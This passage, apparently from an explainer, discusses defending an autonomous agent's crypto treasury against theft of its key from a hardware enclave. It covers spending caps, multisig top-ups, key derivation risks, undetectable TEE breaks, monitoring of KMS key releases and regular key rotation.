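A separate signing enclave doesn't give the same protection if it uses the affected hardware, since the thief can steal that enclave's key and ignore its policy.

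If the treasury can't use a smart account, the fund can keep $350,000 in the agent's address, enough for a week of grants at the daily limit. The remaining $9.65 million stays in a multisig, whose members top up the agent's balance once a week. A thief could take a week's money instead of everything, but people have to sign each top-up, which an autonomous agent was partly meant to avoid.

Dividing the $10 million among ten agent keys may add no protection. If all ten keys come from one root key, whoever steals the root key can calculate them all. If ten copies of the agent run on the same model of processor, an attacker who obtains one key with a forged attestation may be able to obtain the other nine the same way.

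The cap is meant to keep the loss at a level the fund can survive. It can't make an attack unprofitable, because even a balance of $20,000 might tempt a dishonest host when the equipment costs $1,000. For the example agent, the cap is the most useful of the three measures and the only one that still works against a hardware attack nobody has discovered yet.

### Breaks that leave no trace

The depositors may never learn that somebody has broken the enclave. The Battering RAM researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), say their device behaves normally during start-up, passes all the checks, and turns malicious only later. The machine in the TEE.fail test had the best possible trust rating when the researchers took its key. A thief who copies the agent's key may also wait for the treasury to grow before using it.

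An attacker who forges an attestation still has to request the key from the KMS. If the KMS publishes every key release, the developer can compare the releases with the agent's restarts. Two releases in March and only one restart would be a reason to pause the agent and investigate. This check won't help if the host read the key from the genuine agent's memory, because that doesn't require a request to the KMS.

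The fund therefore shouldn't wait for proof. It can move the agent to a newly inspected machine and replace its key once a year, and again whenever researchers publish an attack that affects its processors. With a smart account, this takes a few transactions and some of the signers' time. The account would then reject the old key, even if a thief had copied it months earlier and was waiting for a larger balance.
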